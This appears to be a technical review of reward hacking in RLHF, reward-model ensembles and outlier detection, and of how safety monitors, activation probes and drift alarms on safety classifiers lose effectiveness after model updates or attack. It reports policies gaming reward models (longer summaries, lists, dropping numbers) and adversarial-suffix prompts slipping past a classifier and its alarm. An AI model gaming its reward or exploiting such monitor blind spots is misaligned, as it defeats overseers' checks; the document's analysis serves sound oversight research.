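The raw spread of reward models' scores can be misleading because training on comparisons doesn't fix the zero point of the scale. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten identically configured reward models that scored answers from 1 to 20. On reasoning questions, the median variance of the ten scores for a good answer was 4.44, but the median variance of the gap between the good answer and the bad one was 0.01. Nearly all of the apparent disagreement came from some models giving higher scores to everything. On ordinary chat, the gap had a median variance of 1.38, so the models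 also disagreed about how much better the good answer was.

Taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models can fail as a safeguard when the models' scores are offset from one another. If one of five models scores every answer 3 points lower than the others, the minimum will usually be that model's score, and the ensemble will work like a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a training term that keeps the scores for each pair of answers centred near zero.

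### When every reward model makes the same mistake

*Helping or Herding?* argues that ensembles help but don't solve the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons instead of a gold reward model. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The members of an ensemble could therefore differ in pretraining or only in fine-tuning.

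The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. On a summarisation task, for example, the largest ones averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as reinforcement learning went on.

More varied ensembles worked better. The best of several summaries, as chosen by a single reward model, beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and to 90% with one whose members differed in pretraining. These figures may be too high, because the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. A separate language model not trained on those comparisons detected more reward hacking in the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

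The ensembles also had failures that no cautious score could fix, because every member rewarded them. The list format spread when the chatbot was trained against the full ensemble, as it did with most of the individual models. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the goal was factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with few claims contains few errors.

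Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by saying that separately trained networks tend to disagree about close calls, such as two answers of similar quality, but may all extend the same pattern far from the training data. If longer summaries were slightly better in the data, all five models may give an extremely long summary similarly high scores. Low disagreement can therefore mean either that an answer is familiar or that it is so unfamiliar that all the models are extrapolating in the same way.

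Both studies date from 2023 and used small reward models, with at most 3 billion parameters in the ensembles. Ensembles are still the main way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adapts the worst-case score to DPO. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) confirms the method's limit. It separates errors specific to one member from errors that all members share, and finds that disagreement gives information only about the first kind.

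An alternative is to measure distance from the training data directly. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, do this with a single reward model. They take the list of features e that the model computes for an answer just before the final score, and define the uncertainty as:

uncertainty = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

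M adds up the features of all training answers, and b is a constant. If 10,000 training answers have features pointing in one direction and only ten in another, a new answer in the second direction gets an uncertainty about 32 times as high as one in the first. Unlike disagreement, this uncertainty keeps growing as an answer moves further in an unusual direction. In tests with known true rewards, it rose with the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward. But like other feature distances, it would miss a bad answer whose features look like those of good ones.

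### InfoRM and the share of outliers

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, designed a reward model, InfoRM, to discard features such as length, which may correlate with quality in the comparisons without causing it. InfoRM compresses each prompt and answer into a short code and calculates the score from the code alone. Training favours codes that predict the raters' choices and penalises codes for carrying other information about the text.

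They use the codes to watch for reward hacking in four steps:

1. Compute codes for many answers from the starting policy, and record their mean and covariance.
2. Compute the code of each answer from the policy in training, and measure its Mahalanobis distance from that mean.
3. Turn the distance into a p-value, the probability that an answer from the starting policy would be at least as far away.
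4. Report the share of answers with a p-value below 0.01, which they call the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP).

If the policy hasn't changed, about 10 of 1,000 answers should have p-values below 0.01. If 200 do, the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), the share of answers below that threshold, is 20%. Developers might then stop training or return to an earlier version of the policy.

The p-values assume that the starting policy's codes follow a normal distribution. Miao and colleagues remove extreme codes before the calculation to make this roughly true, but removing them may cause the test to flag more than 1% of ordinary answers. Developers could avoid the assumption by using conformal p-values calibrated on a fresh set of the starting policy's answers.

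In experiments with four language models, the MOP was low early in training against an ordinary reward model, then rose sharply as outliers appeared. It stayed lowest when the policy was trained against InfoRM, particularly with an added penalty on the Mahalanobis distance. The same pattern of outliers appeared across 15 data sets.

The resulting chatbots were usually better too, according to GPT-4. This table gives the percentages of wins and losses for Llama3-8B, with ties making up the rest:

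| Opponent | InfoRM, helpfulness | InfoRM, harmlessness | With distance penalty, helpfulness | With distance penalty, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 40.5 to 20.1 | 69.2 to 6.5 | 41.7 to 19.8 | 72.9 to 5.6 |
| Worst-case ensemble | 36.1 to 21.6 | 49.4 to 12.9 | 37.8 to 20.9 | 55.7 to 10.7 |
| Ordinary reward model with KL penalty | 63.1 to 12.1 | 25.1 to 27.3 | 71.2 to 6.9 | 42.1 to 18.8 |

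Miao and colleagues write that InfoRM consistently outperforms other reward models, but on harmlessness an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty did slightly better than InfoRM without a penalty. With another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, InfoRM lost that comparison 37.8% to 29.7%. The distance penalty seems to matter as much as the compressed code. InfoRM's accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons improved only modestly, for instance from 77.3% to 78.5% on RewardBench with Qwen2.5-7B.

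The evidence that outliers are hacked answers also comes from GPT-4, which Miao and colleagues used to check for known symptoms such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. This supports using the MOP as a warning of those symptoms. If GPT-4 failed to detect a new form of hacking, or rated it highly, it would label those answers as normal, and they could also raise the win rate.

### Error or only change?

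Developers train a policy to change its answers, so distance from the starting policy can't in itself be a sign of error. Suppose training raises a chatbot's share of correct solutions to maths problems from 20% to 80%. If we group answers by whether they are correct, the coverage coefficient is 0.8²/0.2 + 0.2²/0.8, or about 3.3. The spread of lists, a known case of reward hacking, gave 3.4, so by this measure the two changes are about the same size.

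Rashidinejad and Tian stress that reward hacking can occur even when the KL divergence from the starting policy is small. In the example where a bad style grows from 0.1% to 50% of answers, the divergence is about the same as for best-of-42 sampling, which is mild compared with the best-of-12,500 sampling that Coste and colleagues tried.

InfoRM's results suggest that distance can indicate error if it is measured in suitable features. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in InfoRM's codes were consistently the answers that GPT-4 had labelled as hacked. In an ordinary reward model's features, outliers were more scattered and didn't reliably indicate hacking. Even in InfoRM's codes, Mahalanobis distance separated hacked answers clearly, but straight-line distance and the angle between codes did not. The MOP is therefore specific to this kind of reward model and may not work on the one a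 developer already has.

The direct way to distinguish error from change is to ask people about the new answers. Raters could compare 200 outliers and 200 other answers from the new policy with the starting policy's answers to the same prompts. If the outliers mostly lose and the others mostly win, distance is a useful warning for this policy. If both groups win equally often, the outliers are only different. Including the ordinary-looking answers is important because hacked answers that produce familiar codes would be among them. (Using uncertainty to choose which answers to label is a separate technique.)

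### Can caution make reward hacking worse?

Most of these remedies keep the policy close to familiar answers. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that this can increase the damage from reward hacking. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model with DPO at three levels of conservatism, with higher levels holding the policy closer to its starting point. They trained each version further against an ensemble of three reward models and used accuracy on school maths problems as the true measure of performance. Their measure of damage from reward hacking rose with conservatism, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

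They also found that the most conservative policy's answers were slightly closer to the reward models' training data than the least conservative policy's (a distance of 0.163 compared with 0.175), but the three reward models disagreed more about the most conservative policy's answers. If that result holds up, it is another reason not to treat closeness to the training data as proof that scores are reliable.

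The experiment is too small to establish the main claim. Three results fall into increasing order by chance one time in six, so their order alone can't justify the reported p-value below 0.05. All three came from one family of models. The conservatism setting also determined the strength of the second-stage penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the first stage.

The measure of damage is also questionable. It adds up the periods when the normalised reward exceeded the normalised accuracy, but for most of the training the reward was lower, which is the opposite of what reward hacking would produce. In the least conservative run the gap reached about −3 million, which suggests that the calculation divided by a starting value close to zero, in which case the three totals aren't comparable.

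The proposed mechanism has little support either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training makes a policy's answers less varied, which leaves it fewer ways to improve without reward hacking. But the measured variety was nearly the same at all three levels of conservatism, and the proof in the paper's appendix shows that variety should increase with conservatism. Starting with conservative training could still make later hacking worse. Testing this would take more levels of conservatism, several runs at each level, and the same second-stage penalty for every run.

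## When the monitored system or its inputs change

Training a policy changes the answers that a reward model has to score. Similarly, retraining a monitored system can change a safety monitor's detection rate, even if the monitor itself is unchanged, because that rate depends on which hazards the system creates.

### A safer driver and a less effective monitor

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, demonstrated this in a driving simulator. They saved a neural network that drives a car, the controller, at five stages of its training (C1 to C5) and tested each version in the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The monitor never changed. It was an ordinary program that measured distances with a laser scanner and braked if the car was about to hit something.

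Terrosi and colleagues first ran each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed the trip and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before the crash, so it could prevent crashes but not cause them. Their detection rate is the share of crashes the monitor prevented.

| | C2 | C5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default traffic: crashes per km, controller alone | 0.50 | 0.29 |
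| Default traffic: detection rate | 76% | 57% |
| Default traffic: crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles: crashes per km, controller alone | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Twice as many vehicles: detection rate | 75% | 60% |
| Twice as many vehicles: crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

The crash rate with the monitor is the controller's own crash rate times the share of crashes the monitor fails to prevent. In default traffic, that is 0.50 × 0.24 = 0.120 for C2 and 0.29 × 0.43 = 0.125 for C5. C5's extra training cut its own crash rate by 42% but did not make the car safer when the monitor was in use. With twice as many vehicles on the road, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the monitor but 18% more often with it.

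A developer who assumed that the detection rate measured with C2 still held for C5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km, averaged over the four traffic levels. That is 39% below the actual rate of 0.174.

The paper gives no margins of error for these rates. Each controller made 600 trips per traffic level and could crash at most once per trip, so the 4% difference in default traffic could easily be chance. C5's lower detection rate is less likely to be chance, because it was the lowest of the five controllers' rates at every traffic level. More training didn't always hurt, since with the monitor, C5 crashed only about half as often in default traffic as C1, the least trained version.

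Terrosi and colleagues present their results as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is. They trained only one controller, and even its best version crashed every few kilometres. They conclude that developers need to test a learned controller together with its monitor every time they change the controller, which is much more work than testing the two separately.

### Why the remaining hazards are harder

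Suppose the warehouse robot's steering software heads towards a person 50 times a year. In 40 of these cases the person is in plain view, and the monitor catches 95% of them. In the other ten the person steps out from behind shelving, and it catches 10%. The table shows two ways that retraining the steering software could turn out:

| | Plain view | Behind shelving | Detection rate | Missed per year |
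|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 40 | 10 | 78% | 11 |
| Fewer hazards in plain view | 10 | 10 | 52.5% | 9.5 |
| Also faster round corners | 10 | 15 | 44% | 14 |

If retraining removes only the hazards in plain view, the detection rate falls by about a third, even though the monitor is as good as before at detecting each kind of hazard. This selection effect occurs because the steering software has learned to avoid the cases that the monitor would have caught. The robot is still safer than it was, with 9.5 missed hazards a year instead of 11.

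A falling detection rate alone doesn't show that a system has become less safe. The robot becomes more dangerous only if some kind of hazard becomes more frequent, for example because it also starts to take corners faster. If the 18% rise in the driving simulator wasn't chance, C5 must have caused some hard-to-prevent crashes more often than C2 did.

Engineers who have measured a monitor's detection rate for each kind of hazard can recalculate its overall rate for a retrained robot once they know the new mix of hazards. They have to run the robot to learn that mix, and they won't have a measured rate for any new kind of hazard.

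### When an update changes the monitor's own inputs

The driving monitor wasn't learned, and its laser scanner worked the same way whichever controller was driving. A probe is more vulnerable to changes in the monitored system because its inputs are the monitored model's activations, which change when that model is retrained.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open-weight language models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each probe flagged harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, or unsafe prompts among similar safe ones. Duan then froze the probes, updated the models in up to 12 ways, and measured each probe's AUROC again.

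Some updates used quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Others used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of extra weights. Developers can keep these weights separate or merge them into the model. QLoRA applies the same fine-tuning to a quantized model.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost 0.05 or more | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
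|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all types | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

How often probes got worse also depended on what they detected. Across all updates, probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of tests, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for unsafe prompts.

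For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the median detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

Duan's 2,520 tests provide less evidence than 2,520 independent tests would. The 1,680 tests after fine-tuning come from only eight fine-tuned models, each tested at six layers with probes trained on overlapping samples. The gap between quantization and fine-tuning is probably too large for this to explain, but the exact percentages could be quite different for other models.

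Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found a similar gap with two sizes of Qwen2.5. Quantization lowered the AUROC of their ordinary probes by less than 0.01 on the 7-billion-parameter model, but by up to 0.036 on the 3-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning the models on only 256 or 512 examples to refuse harmful requests lowered it by 0.05 to 0.08 on the larger model and by 0.08 to 0.10 on the smaller.

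These probes used the same collection of prompts as Duan's most stable monitor, the one for unsafe prompts. That monitor's stability seems to depend on the details of the fine-tuning, so developers shouldn't exempt such probes from testing.

### Repairing a stale probe

A probe can fail after a model update even if the model still contains all the information the probe needs. Suppose a model has two features, and the probe's score is the value of the first. Before the update, harmful prompts have activations near (3, 0) and harmless ones near (−3, 0). Afterwards they are near (0, 3) and (0, −3). The old probe now gives every prompt a score near zero, but a new probe that used the second feature would separate harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly.

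Duan's results fit this picture. In 42 tests, probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

Duan also tried a repair that, unlike retraining, doesn't need labelled prompts. Developers run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, then fit a linear map from the new activations to the old ones. In the example, this map would move the second feature back into first place. Developers then apply the frozen probe to the mapped activations.

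Of 216 cases Duan examined, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all of them. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. That criterion is lenient, but typical results were much better than it required. For personal information, the median AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally.

This method requires developers to keep a copy of the old model. If an update changes how the model represents a rare kind of attack that is missing from the prompts used to fit the map, the map may be wrong for that attack even though the overall AUROC looks fully restored. Developers could check for this by fitting the map without some kinds of attack and then testing on those.

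Bakker and Louizos tried to make probes less sensitive to model updates. They described each prompt by the angles between its activations and those of a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, and trained the probe on these angles. When they combined activations from six layers, the probes' AUROC fell after fine-tuning by at most 0.012 on the larger model and by 0.033 to 0.042 on the smaller. Probes that used one layer at a time did worse than an ordinary probe in most of the larger model's tests, with losses of 0.065 to 0.13, so anchors alone aren't enough.

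Their results also suggest that real updates are more complicated than the two-feature example. Rotation preserves angles, so if an update only rotated the activations, developers could cancel its effect exactly by running the anchors through the updated model too. Rerunning the anchors helped little with the six-layer probes and sometimes increased the loss.

Using a probe on an entirely different model is even riskier. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict whether a language model's solution to a maths problem would be correct, then applied them unchanged to GPT-OSS-20B. Their AUROC was about 0.53, barely better than guessing, while a probe trained on that model's own activations reached 0.79.

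### Can developers predict which probes will fail?

Duan trained a predictor of how much performance a probe would lose after an update, using information available beforehand, such as the type of probe, its layer, its original AUROC and the geometry of the activations. On families of updates left out of training, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect ordering. A simple table of average losses reached 0.58.

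For a model left out of the predictor's training, the correlation was 0.67, only slightly higher than the table's 0.64. The study included only two models, so the predictor had little data on how models differ. Duan recommends using the predictor to decide which probes to test first, but still testing them.

A monitor's confidence is a poor guide to whether it still works. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated small changes in the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) that safety classifiers use as input. The classifiers broke down at a drift of about 1% to 2%. Their accuracy, averaged over the two classes, could fall to 50–55%, close to guessing, while their mean confidence stayed at 70–75%. The drift was artificial, so these percentages don't show how large a real update would have to be to cause the same failure.

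### An alarm on the stream of scores

Inputs can also change while both models stay the same, for example when a warehouse takes on seasonal staff. Labels that would reveal new errors often arrive late or never, so engineers look for changes in the monitor's scores instead. They compare recent scores with a stored sample from a trusted period.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

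D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. Suppose the reference scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and the recent scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. At x = 0.3, four of the five reference scores are at or below x, but only one of the five recent scores is. The gap of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 is the largest at any x, so D is 0.6.

Two sets of five scores from the same continuous distribution show a gap of 0.6 or more about 36% of the time, so the gap here is no reason for alarm. With 100 scores in each set, a gap of 0.3 or more would occur by chance less than once in 4,000 comparisons.

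Engineers repeat the comparison with each new score, so a threshold for a single comparison isn't enough. They can set the threshold by simulation, running the alarm on many streams in which nothing changes and recording the largest D in each. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) used 50 such streams and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of the recorded values.

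With so few streams, the threshold depends on two or three extreme values. Leong measured false-alarm rates from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. These rates also apply only to streams of 500 prompts, the length tested. The warehouse camera takes 500 frames in 50 seconds, so a 3% false-alarm rate per 500 frames would mean about 50 false alarms a day. The engineers would need to simulate much longer streams, preferably with one frame per scene.

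### Detection and delay

Leong tested the alarm on four classifiers that score prompts as safe or harmful. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new type, such as paraphrased harmful requests, known jailbreaks, or requests with a suffix designed to fool a classifier. Each of the 800 runs had a paired stream with no change.

In 86.8% of runs, the alarm fired after the change and no alarm fired on the paired stream. The alarm eventually fired in every run, so the other 13.2% of runs all had a false alarm, either before the change or on the paired stream. With a window of 100 prompts, the average delay was 39.7 prompts.

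A delay of roughly this size follows from the definition of D. If the new prompts have completely different scores from the old ones, D rises by about 0.01 for each new prompt that enters a window of 100. One of Leong's thresholds was 0.29, so D reaches it after about 29 new prompts, or later if the scores overlap.

By the same arithmetic, small changes can go unnoticed indefinitely. If 10% of the stream changes permanently, D settles near 0.1 and may never reach the threshold. In a simulation by Leong, the KS alarm detected 80% of cases only when at least 20% of the stream changed. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a 4% change after about 930 prompts. But two tests of CUSUM on more varied traffic gave conflicting results, and in one its false-alarm rate approached 100%.

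### A changed stream or a failing monitor?

The new prompts in Leong's tests were mostly harmful, while the reference prompts were all harmless. Even a perfect classifier would have set off the alarm, since its scores would have jumped from near 0 to near 1. Leong states explicitly that the 86.8% measures detection of a changed stream, not detection of a drop in accuracy.

A failing monitor may not set off the alarm. Leong took 22 harmful prompts with suffixes that had made one classifier score them as safe, and fed them into that classifier's stream. The classifier's alarm missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because successful attacks get the same low scores as harmless prompts. Every run used the same 22 prompts, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't give a reliable miss rate.

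The same problem arises without an attacker when hazards are rare. Suppose people are in the robot's path in 1% of frames, and the staff get new grey uniforms that the monitor misclassifies as shelving. Its detection rate could fall from 90% to zero, but only 1% of the scores would change. The underlying score distribution would therefore shift by at most 0.01, which is far too little to reach a threshold near 0.29.

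More varied inputs can cause many false alarms even when they are harmless. Leong calibrated the KS alarm for one classifier on prompts from a single collection, then ran it on harmless prompts from five sources, including creative writing and computer code. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixed prompts brought it down to 2.6%. The rate could be higher on real traffic, because Leong had first removed prompts that the classifier scored as harmful, including 62% of the creative writing.

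Some evidence links greater distance from the training data to more errors. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise safe, moderate and dangerous driving in a simulator. For one classifier, the average KS distance from the training data was 0.083 for misclassified samples and 0.019 for correctly classified ones.

They then tried to separate batches in which every classification was wrong from batches in which 80% were right. With moderate drivers, they found workable thresholds for most of their distance measures, but the trade-off between real and false alarms was much worse with dangerous drivers. A monitor in use is more likely to make a few errors among many correct answers, which is harder to detect than a batch of only errors.

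Farhad and colleagues chose the window size using a power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. Their test needed up to 91 samples, and they added a margin to reach 120 frames, or four seconds of driving.

Detecting smaller differences takes far more data. A standard test needs about 100 independent samples in each group to detect a difference in average score of 0.4 standard deviations 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, it needs about 1,600 in each group.

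A stream alarm with a four-second window is too slow to protect the person in front of the robot, so it is more useful for prompting engineers to label a random sample of recent frames. The sample should include plenty of low-scoring frames, because missed people would be in those.

### Reweighting after an alarm

An alarm can also trigger an automatic correction. One candidate is conformal prediction, which uses the same ranking idea as conformal p-values but gives each input a set of possible labels. The aim might be for 90% of the sets to contain the right label. For a warehouse frame, the set could contain "person", "clear", both or neither, and the robot would proceed only if the set contained "clear" alone.

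To build the sets, engineers take calibration frames with known labels and compute an error score for each: 1 minus the probability the monitor assigned to the correct label. They then choose a threshold at or above about 90% of these scores. For a new frame, they include every label whose score is within the threshold.

This works only while new frames come from the same distribution as the calibration frames. Suppose 90 of 100 calibration frames are daytime frames with error scores up to 0.2, and the other ten are night frames with scores spread between 0.2 and 0.8. The threshold is then about 0.2. If night frames later make up half of the stream, only about half of the prediction sets will contain the right label.

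Reweighting corrects for this by giving each calibration frame the weight:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Each day frame gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each night frame gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The ten night frames now make up half the total weight. To include 90% of the weight, the threshold has to include four-fifths of the night frames, which moves it to about 0.68.

Nobody knows these probabilities for prompts or images, so Leong estimated the weights by training a second classifier to tell old prompts from new ones by their embeddings. An old prompt gets a high weight if the classifier assigns it a high probability of being new.

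This failed for three of the four safety classifiers. Their embeddings had 768 to 4,096 dimensions, but there were only 300 calibration prompts. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can usually separate any two groups perfectly, even if they don't differ meaningfully. Here it classified every calibration prompt as old with complete certainty, so all 300 got the lowest weight Leong allowed, 0.1, and equal weights barely change the threshold.

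Leong checked this explanation on one of the three by randomly splitting prompts from a single source into two groups. The second classifier was 94% accurate on the prompts it had trained on, but its AUROC on other prompts was 0.53. It had memorised which group each training prompt belonged to, since the random groups had no real difference to learn.

The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a common diagnostic that people usually want to be high, but it would make this failure look like success. For 300 weights of 0.1, it is 30²/3, or 300, the highest possible value. In the most successful case without any repair, where the share of sets with the right label rose from 39.5% to 78.5%, it was only 46.

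Reducing the embeddings to the 32 directions of greatest variation made reweighting work for two of the affected classifiers. On known jailbreaks, the share of sets labeled correctly rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 directions, the weights collapsed again for ShieldGemma, and with 128 they collapsed for both. Leong measured this recovery for only one type of change, so 32 isn't a safe default for other systems.

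The calibration prompts were also all harmless, while the new ones all counted as harmful. Reweighting assumes that similar inputs keep the same correct label, so the theory doesn't guarantee these gains. Leong also didn't record how many sets contained both labels. A set with both always includes the right one, so a classifier that answered "safe or harmful" to every prompt would score 100%.

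## How much failure-free operation would justify trust

Engineers can also bound the miss rate directly by running the monitor on a random sample of real operation and counting its misses. The sample will include rare and unfamiliar inputs about as often as they occur, so engineers don't have to identify those inputs or measure their distance from the training data.

### The rule of three

If a monitor misses each hazard independently with probability p, the chance that it catches n hazards in a row is (1 − p)^n. To get a 95% upper bound on p, engineers find the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

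(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a monitor catches 300 hazards without a miss, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%. To show with 95% confidence that it misses at most one hazard in 10,000, engineers need 29,956 hazards without a miss, or 46,050 for 99% confidence.

The 95% means that a monitor with a miss rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record. It is not the probability that the monitor is good enough.

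A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the engineers would then need about 47,400 hazards in total. Even a monitor that misses one hazard in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 hazards without a miss. If the engineers retrain the monitor after a miss, they have to restart the count because it is a new monitor.

Reward models make errors far too often for failure-free operation to serve as evidence. If one misranks 160 of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, engineers can estimate its error rate at 16%, give or take about 2 percentage points. That estimate applies only to answers from the policy that produced those pairs.

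### Only hazards count as trials

At ten frames a second, the warehouse camera records 30,000 frames in 50 minutes. Nearly all show a clear path, so they provide no evidence about misses. All the frames from one encounter with a person count as a single trial. If each robot heads towards a person 50 times a year, a fleet of 100 robots needs six years to meet 30,000 hazards. The engineers could save time by staging hazards with volunteers, but these wouldn't be a random sample of the hazards robots meet in operation.

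A clean record limits only the rate of misses that reviewers would notice. If they overlook half of all misses, the bound on the true miss rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

The right label can be hard to determine even with a complete recording. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes this problem for a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. If the monitor allows the movement, later events usually show whether that was right. If it brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented a crash. Engineers then have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on their simulation.

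### From RAND's mileage to Waymo's record

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States averaged 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to drive that far.

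That distance is now achievable. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The human figure includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74%.

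The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently reached a similar conclusion from about 50 million earlier miles. The institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a later period and a different class of crash.

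This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on average, on the streets where they drive. It doesn't answer RAND's question about deaths, because Waymo's published rates combine deaths with serious injuries. It also measures the whole car's safety, so it doesn't give a miss rate for any one learned component.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones and that one had tried to pass a police traffic break. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. On 5 November, three cars had entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from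 state freeways* (2026).

The ban and the 82% figure are compatible. Waymo compares its cars with a human figure that covers surface streets but not freeways. Driving into a closure also counts as an injury crash only if somebody is hurt. Even a dangerous weakness can have little effect on an average if it rarely comes up. If a situation arose once per million miles and caused an injury crash one time in ten, the 82% reduction would fall only to about 80%.

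The three cars on Route 101 also show why trials from a fleet may not be independent. They presumably ran the same software and encountered the same closure, so their errors count as closer to one independent trial than to three.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The rule of three doesn't use anything engineers knew before the trial. Bayesian inference can, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people could justify such a prior, and the result depends heavily on it when no failures have been observed.

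Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few prior beliefs. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) mainly uses an engineering goal ε and the prior confidence θ that the car's failure rate is no higher than ε. Many prior distributions fit these beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the final claim that the failure rate is at most p.

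For a clean record, the worst prior has only two possible failure rates. It puts probability θ exactly at ε, where a car that meets the goal is least likely to have a clean record. It puts the rest just above p, where an unsafe car is most likely to have one. After n miles without a failure, the confidence is:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Zhao and colleagues work this out for RAND's target. The claim is that a car is at least as safe as a human driver, so p is 1.09 per 100 million miles. The engineering goal is to be 100 times safer. Reaching 95% confidence means reaching odds of 19 to 1, and the number of miles depends on how far the odds have to rise:

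| Prior confidence in the goal | Prior odds | Required increase in the odds | Fatality-free miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.1 times | 69 million |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 19 times | 273 million |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 171 times | 476 million |

The paper reports the first and last rows, and the middle row follows from the same formula. Someone who starts with even odds needs almost the same distance as in RAND's calculation. The first row requires less driving because it assumes 90% confidence, before any road test, that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver.

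Suppose the engineers are 90% confident that the warehouse monitor misses at most one hazard in 100,000. To support the claim that it misses at most one in 10,000, they would need about 8,300 hazards without a miss instead of about 30,000. If their prior confidence were 10%, they would need about 57,000.

The 90% needs supporting evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting it by verifying simple safety systems that don't rely on machine learning. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) adds the track record of similar systems that passed similar checks. Neither kind of evidence offers much support for a new vision monitor, whose miss rate may be 2% at one site and 28% at the next. For such a monitor, the last row of the table is probably a better guide than the first.

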